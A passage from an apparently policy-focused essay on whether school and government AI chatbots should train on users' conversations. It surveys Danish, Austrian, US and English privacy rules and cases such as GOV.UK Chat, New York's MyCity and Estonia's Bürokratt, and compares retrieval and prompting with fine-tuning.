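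The case continued on January 29, 2026, when the regulator seriously criticised 51 municipalities after examining how they had checked the companies outside the EU that process data for Google. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports that the regulator also warned them to apply the settings KL had specified, because these keep Google's services within the permitted purposes. A national agreement can therefore still fail locally if a municipality doesn't apply the settings. The regulator added that the municipalities could have avoided the case by making the necessary assessments before buying the product.

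### Austria: a ministry that could not explain its supplier's purposes

A pupil in Austria asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held about her and received an incomplete answer. In June 2024 she complained through her father and noyb, a privacy campaign group. Her school had chosen the product in 2018 from several cloud services that the education ministry offered.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), found the school and the ministry jointly responsible for using the product. Austrian law makes school heads responsible for answering pupils' requests and the ministry responsible for the systems it provides, but the authority held that a controller can't be responsible for only one aspect of data protection. It also found that Microsoft's American parent company was a controller of the data it used for its own purposes. It dismissed the complaint against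 the regional education directorate, which had no influence on the arrangement.

Microsoft's stated purposes included "business modelling", combating fraud and improving core functions such as accessibility. At a hearing, the ministry's representatives could not explain what business modelling meant, and the Datenschutzbehörde had the impression that Microsoft had not fully informed them during the contract negotiations. The authority ordered Microsoft to explain terms such as "business modelling" clearly to the girl, and to disclose whether it had sent her data to LinkedIn, OpenAI or the advertising company Xandr, all named in logs of her use. The logs don't show that anyone trained a model on her work.

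The school and the ministry could not excuse their incomplete answer by saying that Microsoft held the data. They had to get the missing information, and Microsoft had to help them. A school that buys an AI tutor could face the same demand if a parent asks what the vendor does with a child's conversations.

Microsoft appealed on November 11, 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. On January 21, 2026, the authority ruled on a second complaint and gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using cookies that were not technically necessary. Microsoft told AFP that it was reviewing the decision. The school and the ministry said they had not known about the tracking cookies before the complaints, according to noyb (2026).

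*Microsoft violates children's privacy*, by noyb, argues that schools can only accept or reject Microsoft's terms. This fairly describes the position of a single school. But the ministry had negotiated for schools across the country and still didn't know what it had agreed to, so buying together helps only if the buyer has the expertise to question the supplier.

### American rules: the school official and the parent

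In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally requires a parent's written consent before a school discloses a pupil's records. Under the "school official" exception, a school can share them without consent with a company that does work the school would otherwise give to its own staff. The school must directly control how the company uses the records, and the company can use them only for that work.

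An AI tutor can meet these conditions. A vendor that trained its general model on identifiable essays would probably fall outside the exception, because the school did not hire it to do that. But FERPA stops applying once the vendor has properly removed the identifying details, and the US Education Department's 2015 model contract terms allow vendors to use de-identified data for product development. European law is stricter here, since the Austrian authority treats removing the details as itself a use of personal data.

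FERPA is also weakly enforced. Parents can't sue under it, and the government has never used its main sanction, withdrawing a school's federal funding.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents more say by requiring companies to get verifiable parental consent before they collect personal information online from children under 13. The FTC amended its rule under the act in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes.

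Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* explains that under the amended COPPA rule, a company needs a separate opt-in from parents before it discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC does not consider disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" integral, according to its commentary quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

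Suppose a company builds a reading tutor on another developer's model. The tutor has to send a ten-year-old's question to that developer to get an answer, so this disclosure is integral to the service. If the developer also wants to train on the question, the parents must agree separately. But if the tutor company trains its own model on the question, that training discloses nothing to a third party, so the rule on separate consent doesn't apply. The company still needs parental consent to collect and use the data, and must publish why it keeps children's data and when it will delete it.

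Under older Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guidance, a school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for an educational purpose and for no other commercial purpose. In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this arrangement into its children's privacy rule and letting schools authorise a company to use the data to improve the specific service they had chosen. *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) left these changes out to avoid a conflict with planned changes to FERPA, the federal student privacy law. American schools therefore still lack a clear rule on whether they can let a vendor improve its tutor with young pupils' data.

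### England: who owns the homework

In its policy on generative AI, England's Department for Education tells schools not to let anyone train a model on pupils' original work without permission, unless a copyright exception applies. A pupil owns the copyright in her essay, so only she can give permission, or a parent if she is too young, and the school can't give it for her. Work that a teacher produces for the job usually belongs to the employer.

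The department's product safety standards, first published in January 2025 and revised a year later, apply the same principle to suppliers. A supplier should not collect, store or share work for commercial purposes, including training, fine-tuning and improving products, unless its copyright owner agrees. The standards are guidance, but a school can make them part of its contract.

The copyright rule protects an essay better than the short questions pupils type into a chatbot. The department thinks answers to multiple-choice questions are unlikely to qualify for copyright. But a company trying to find out where pupils get stuck would learn more from thousands of chatbot questions than from finished essays, so data protection law has to protect those questions.

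### Three ways to supply a school chatbot

Schools can buy a commercial education edition, such as ChatGPT Edu or Gemini in Google Workspace for Education. Estonia instead negotiated a national agreement. Its AI Leap programme, run by a foundation with public and private money, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students. The programme works with OpenAI and Google, and its organisers wanted a chatbot that would guide students with questions instead of simply giving answers.

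The Australian state of New South Wales built its own tool, NSWEduChat, on top of commercial language models. The state's education department first tried it in 16 schools in 2024 and opened it to all public school pupils from Year 5 upwards in October 2025. It too asks guiding questions, and it is limited to educational topics.

| | Commercial education edition | Estonia's AI Leap | NSWEduChat |
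|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tutor's behaviour? | The vendor, though school administrators can change some settings | OpenAI and Google, after negotiation with the foundation | The department, through its prompts and filters, within the limits of the base model |
| Do pupils' chats train a model? | Not the vendor's general models, by default | Not the companies' general models | Not outside companies' models |
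| Who keeps what people learn from its use? | The vendor keeps improvements to the product; the school keeps its own materials | Researchers and the foundation keep their findings; the companies keep the models | The department keeps its prompts, filters and records |

None of these arrangements depends on training a general model on pupils' chats, and the people who run them can still learn from use. If many pupils misunderstand how NSWEduChat explains fractions, the department can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, though it will have to test its prompts and filters again whenever the base model is retired. Estonia's foundation would have to ask its suppliers to change their products, and a single school with a commercial edition could do little more than report the problem.

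Bastani and colleagues showed how much an AI tutor's instructions matter in an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A second version had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. Students who used it did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The researchers did this by changing the prompt, without training the model on anything the students wrote. Training it on students' ratings could undo the benefit, since students may prefer a chatbot that does their homework for them.

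### Los Angeles: the company behind "Ed" collapses

The Los Angeles school district signed a contract worth up to $6 million with AllHere, a small start-up, for a custom chatbot called Ed that would draw on pupils' records to give them personal advice. The district launched Ed in March 2024. That June, AllHere sent most of its staff home because it was running out of money, and the district switched the chatbot off, having already paid about $3 million. It kept the surrounding website, which linked to other learning materials.

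A former AllHere engineer told the news site The 74 that Ed put pupils' personal information into its prompts even when it wasn't needed, and sent data to servers abroad, against the district's policies. The district's inspector general opened an investigation. AllHere later went into bankruptcy, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors.

The district had promised to protect pupils' data, but a contract that requires a supplier to delete or return data works only if the supplier still has someone to do it. If the district keeps the records on its own systems and gives the supplier only temporary access, it can cut off that access the day the supplier fails. To keep the product running, it also needs its own copy of the prompts and software. With these precautions, the district would have had less to recover from AllHere after it went bankrupt.

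### Parents, schools, regulators and pupils

Parents can weigh a use of data against what they know about their child, and they have no stake in the school's deal with the vendor. But a parent who refuses needs to know that the child will get the same lessons. If a class of 28 uses the tutor for every assignment and three families refuse any use of it for their children, the teacher has to prepare separate work for those three pupils, who will stand out. Refusing only commercial training can be much easier, if the vendor can exclude a child's conversations from it without removing her from the service.

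Parental control can also harm a child's privacy. A 15-year-old may ask a chatbot about her sexuality, or about violence at home. COPPA lets parents see the information a company has collected from a younger child, and FERPA generally gives them access to school records until the child turns 18. A parent should be able to keep these conversations out of a vendor's model without reading them. A school can protect the pupil's privacy from both the vendor and her family by deleting the conversations soon, although it may need to pass on signs that she is in danger.

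Many schools don't know what their software does. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, inspected schools in 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that they had not properly assessed hundreds of digital tools before using them. Several municipalities asked for more national coordination. But parents and pupils in British government research in 2024 preferred that schools control the use of pupils' work and data, and had very little trust in technology companies. Schools could earn parents' and pupils' trust more easily if a national body checked each product once than if every head teacher had to read the contract.

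Regulators have achieved the clearest results. Google agreed to stop using data for the disputed purposes only after the Danish regulator ordered the municipalities to comply, and 53 of them negotiated through one association. But the process was slow. The boy whose name appeared on YouTube was eight when his father complained and about 13 when Google agreed. A regulator can also forbid a use of data without having a view on how a tutor should explain fractions.

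Even pupils who are too young to authorise training can try out new versions, point out confusing explanations and say when the hints become annoying. Older pupils should be able to refuse commercial training even when their parents have agreed to it, since the conversations are the pupils' own.

A vendor that needs real conversations could recruit volunteers outside lessons, with permission from both the pupil and a parent. The group would be less representative than a whole school, but nobody's lessons would depend on joining. If the vendor kept what the model learned from these conversations in an adapter that it replaced each year, a pupil who changed her mind could also have her conversations left out of the next one.

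## Government chatbots: should they learn from the public at all?

A public body can avoid most of these disputes by forbidding anyone to train a model on what people tell its services. Staff can still read the logs, rewrite unclear pages and adjust the chatbot's instructions, none of which changes the model's weights. The ban spares parents a decision about training and trustees a negotiation over an adapter. GSA's clause for US agencies makes this ban the default.

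### The case for leaving the weights alone

A ban on learning from residents' conversations prevents the model from repeating them. If a resident asks the city to delete her question about a violent partner, the city only has to delete the log. The ban protects her best if the city also deletes its logs early.

Staff can also trace a wrong answer to a page, which makes it easier to find out who is responsible for the mistake. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, then New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the case on a panel and warned that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

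A ban also makes answers more stable, so a council's test results stay valid until somebody changes the model, the prompt or the documents. The vendor may still replace the model, but the public's reactions won't alter it from week to week.

The main objection is that editing can't fix every fault. Rewriting a page corrects the answer about one benefit, but the model may still misread exceptions on all the other pages. It may also write poorly in a language with few speakers, or fail when several rules apply to someone's situation. And the vendor will keep learning from its consumer products, where the public body has no say.

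### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. GDS still called it experimental in August, in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

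The chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's servers. GDS first removes government pages that are likely to contain personal data and splits the remaining 100,000 or so into about 700,000 passages. Software rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. If the question passes, a model classifies it and a search finds passages with a similar meaning. Claude writes an answer from those passages, and another check can block it before the user sees it.

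GDS can improve each of these steps by studying what people ask. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how staff reviewed conversations, changed the order of search results, rewrote the system prompt and added a step that sorts questions by type. GDS does not train the model, according to the official record that DSIT, its parent department, published in October 2025. GDS pairs sample questions with ideal answers, but uses them only for testing.

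GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, so many of the failures were incomplete answers. In the app trial, 73% of users found the chatbot useful, based on only 45 survey responses.

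GDS attributes the gain in accuracy to its own data scientists and to advances in the underlying models, without saying how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Anthropic changing the weights using data other than citizens' conversations. A service's model can still change even if training on those conversations is banned.

Even 90% accuracy leaves many mistakes in a large service. The government's helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*, a guide from a British group that helps people on low incomes with tax. Suppose the chatbot took over a tenth of those calls and performed as it did in the trials:

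Answers given: 10,000 × 0.88 = 8,800 a day

Wrong or incomplete answers: 8,800 × 0.10 = 880 a day

GDS won't correct the chatbot's mistakes one question at a time, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every change has to work across all of them. Departments can still rewrite their own pages, but other fixes have to be general. People hope training will also produce general fixes.

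The British government also plans to work with Anthropic to develop and pilot a related GOV.UK assistant that would give tailored advice (Roche, 2026, *UK Government Partners with Anthropic to Launch AI-Powered Assistant*). An assistant can do this without further training if software adds the person's circumstances to the prompt. But its logs would then reveal more about that person than a general question about tax would, so it would need stricter rules on who can read them.

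### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. In 2024, reporters found that it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city added warnings and improved some answers, but also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

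Matthew Fraser, New York City's technology commissioner, told the city council in September 2024 that the city collected the questions people asked its MyCity chatbot and data on the accuracy of the answers, but not users' identities. His staff maintained the chatbot and paid for the vendor's licences, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). In 2025 they added articles from 311, the city's information service. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the same hearing that Microsoft had refused to explain the chatbot's training data because it was proprietary (*Testimony by Kate Brennan, Associate Director of AI Now Institute*, 2024). Staff could therefore edit the chatbot's documents but not examine what the model had learned before they bought it.

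Those edits didn't make the chatbot reliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a test in which the chatbot said it had no information about business waste, then gave a detailed answer when auditors repeated the question. It also failed to help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors put the words in a more usual order. People still learning English would be more likely to run into this fault. A ban on training doesn't make an already inconsistent system consistent.

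The city and the auditors disagreed about how bad the chatbot was. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions but left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which treats everybody who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is a good estimate of satisfaction, because only about 3% of the answers received a rating. The city also claimed at least 95% accuracy, but the auditors calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% from the city's August data.

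These numbers also weaken the case for training on ratings. Even if every rating had been correct, 70 in two months would have taught a model very little. City staff learned more when they checked 48 questions the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration took the chatbot down by February 4, 2026. An older city chatbot on youth and community programmes, which gives only preset answers, receives an average of 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State (2026). This simpler tool seems to have had far more use, though requests and questions may not be equivalent. Mamdani has since announced plans to hire technologists to build more of the city's tools and rely less on vendors (City & State, *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, 2026).

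### Estonia's Bürokratt

Estonia has moved away from training its public chatbots. The state's Information System Authority (RIA) develops Bürokratt, open-source software that links the chatbots of different agencies. In the first version, staff had to teach each chatbot a fixed set of questions and answers. The newer version gives a large language model passages from sources the agency has chosen. RIA's own help site was the first to use it. Apolitical's *Bürokratt* reports that RIA found the new version gave better answers with less upkeep, but RIA has published few measurements to support this.

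Each agency runs its own copy of Bürokratt, usually on the state's cloud, and keeps its data separate. Staff review conversations and correct the source material when an answer is wrong, according to RIA's *Algoritmi kasutuse ülevaade* (2024), its entry for a planned public register of algorithms. Users can rate a conversation, and a human can take over if the chatbot can't help. In September 2025, only one agency had the language-model version on its public website, while more than ten were testing it (Liutkevičius, *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides*, 2025). By March 2026, Bürokratt as a whole was running in 22 public services, according to the OECD's page *Burokratt* (2025, since updated).

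| | GOV.UK Chat | MyCity chatbot | Bürokratt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the model? | Anthropic, through Amazon's cloud | OpenAI, through Microsoft's cloud | RIA supplies the software; its 2024 entry refers to OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| What happens to the logs? | GDS keeps them for 12 months; Anthropic has no access | City staff analysed them without users' identities | Each agency keeps its data separate, and its staff review conversations |
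| Who corrects the answers? | Departments edit their pages; GDS changes the search, prompts and filters | City staff, with some vendor support | The agency's staff |
| Do conversations change the weights? | No | The city reported adding documents, not training | Staff trained the older chatbots by hand; the newer version uses documents instead |
| Status in late 2026 | In the GOV.UK app, on an opt-in basis | Closed in February | In use |

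### How much can documents and prompts do?

An answer can go wrong because the search step misses the right page or because the model misreads it. Suppose the search succeeds 90% of the time, and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time:

Current accuracy: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

With search improved to 97%: 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 92%

With the model's reading improved to 99%: 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 89%

In this invented case, better search helps more than even very successful training. If the search were already nearly perfect, training would help more. A public body should therefore find out where its chatbot's errors come from before asking for permission to train it.

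Experiments mostly favour letting a model look up new facts in documents over training it on them. Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft compared the two in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2024), using multiple-choice questions about recent events. One small model answered 48% correctly on its own and 50% after further training on the relevant articles. Training on many paraphrases of the articles raised the score to 59%, but letting the model look up passages while it answered raised it to about 88%. The researchers wrote the questions from the same articles, so the right passages were easier to find than they would be from a resident's vague description of her problem.

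Soudani and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval also beat fine-tuning by a large margin on the least popular topics they tested. This partly answers the worry about rare situations, as long as somebody has written a page about them. GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer or none when government guidance doesn't cover a question. Training on past conversations would be a risky way to fill that gap, because the model might learn a rule that no department had approved.

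Models can also reason more flexibly about text in their prompt than about text they were trained on. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave models the same invented facts either in training or in the prompt. The models were generally better at drawing certain conclusions, such as reversing a relationship, when the facts were in the prompt. A benefits chatbot has to do something similar when it applies a general rule to one person's job and rent.

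But fine-tuning can add something retrieval doesn't. In a study of farming questions, Balaguer and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) found that fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than six percentage points and retrieval added another five.

Better instructions can replace some of the training that teaches a model how to do a task. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA, a method in which a model analyzes failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. On four tasks, GEPA beat a standard form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, by an average of 10%. Ziems and colleagues (2025) then combined prompt rewriting with reinforcement learning. The combination improved accuracy by 11% over the original model, but by only 5% over prompt rewriting alone.

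None of these studies tested a public service, and many used small models. They suggest that, without changes to its model's weights, a government chatbot can get most of the improvement in its factual answers and perhaps half, as a rough estimate, of the improvement in how it handles a task. Cursor's small gains from training on programmers' reactions are consistent with this.

### Small languages, and India's alternative

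Documents and prompts help least when a model handles the language poorly. The Institute of the Estonian Language found that models vary in how well they handle Estonian and that cheaper ones often do worse, according to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal*. It wants Estonia to supply good training data instead of just adopting other countries' technology. Sirts (2025), who works on Estonian language models, considers it unrealistic to build one from scratch because there is too little Estonian text, and argues that synthetic or machine-translated text can't replace text originally written in Estonian.

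Adapting an existing model is more practical. Kuulmets and colleagues at the University of Tartu (2024) significantly improved an open model's Estonian with relatively little extra training. Estonia planned to start work on an Estonian-adapted model for Bürokratt in 2026, according to GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’*. Bulgaria's tax agency already uses BgGPT, which the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT developed from an open Google model.

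Developers can change a model's weights without training it on private conversations with a public service. India's Bhashini programme, which the government launched in 2022 to make digital services available in Indian languages, asks volunteers to contribute language data. On its Bhasha Daan ("language donation") website, they can read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings, translate text and check one another's work.

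Researchers at AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras that works with Bhashini, also went out and recorded 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 22 languages (Javed and colleagues, 2024, *IndicVoices*). Most of it was spontaneous, which is closer to how people talk to a service than reading from a script. They used the recordings to train a speech recognition model for all 22 languages, which they released openly.

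The people who donated their speech knew they were helping to build language technology, and nobody had to take part to get a benefit or see a doctor. But a ministry can't learn from donated speech which of its forms people misunderstand, and volunteers may describe their problems more clearly than someone about to lose her home. A ministry could use donated speech to improve the model's language, and use its own logs to find unclear pages.

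### The vendor learns anyway

GOV.UK Chat uses the same model as Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, according to GDS's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). People who ask Claude about tax from a personal account may help to train a later version unless they opt out, but people who ask GOV.UK Chat don't. If GDS later moves to the newer version, the public service will benefit from what Claude users typed, but Anthropic will have decided what counted as a good answer.

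People who use consumer chatbots aren't a fair sample of those who need public services. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites Ofcom figures in which 54% of British adults said they used AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. Those who don't may include many who most need help with benefits. A government could reduce this bias by giving vendors invented examples of difficult cases, written by caseworkers and advice charities. It would have to keep a separate set of examples secret for testing.

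Governments have adopted much the same rule for their staff. GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that federal employees could try models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GSA manages the cloud infrastructure, and agency data reportedly doesn't train the companies' models. San Francisco's employees use Microsoft's Copilot under city guidelines and a law that requires openness about AI tools. Privacy International still asks whether Microsoft can see residents' personal data in staff emails and how long it keeps that data, and a promise not to train on the data doesn't answer either question.

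### What people are told, and what they accept

Spain's data protection authority advises people to check whether a chatbot keeps learning from conversations (AEPD's *Recommendations for users in the use of chatbots with artificial intelligence*). This is sensible advice, but government notices don't always make it easy to follow. GTAI, Germany's trade promotion agency, tells users that it collects their data to improve its chatbot, uses it only for statistics and deletes it after 90 days. A reader could reasonably infer that no training takes place, but GTAI doesn't say so directly.

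New users of GOV.UK Chat see three short messages about its purpose, the need to check its answers and the use of their data. Under the terms in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), they must agree not to enter personal data and accept responsibility for checking answers. That is a lot to ask of people who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't understand the official pages.

Many people would probably welcome a clear ban on commercial training. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British residents and reported in 2025 that 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI. The question was about companies, so the result doesn't show that people would object to a council training its own copy. In the NHS England workshops, most participants were willing to give up their opt-out when the health service used records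 to improve its own services.

GDS's statement that it trains no model is in a technical record that few users will read. The privacy notice, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, says that Anthropic can't see the conversations and that GDS uses them to "provide, secure and improve" the service, but it doesn't expressly rule out training by GDS itself. GDS can also change the notice with immediate effect, although it relies on users' consent and would probably need to ask again before using their conversations for a purpose as different as training. GDS could make this clearer by adding a sentence to the notice promising not to train on users' conversations.
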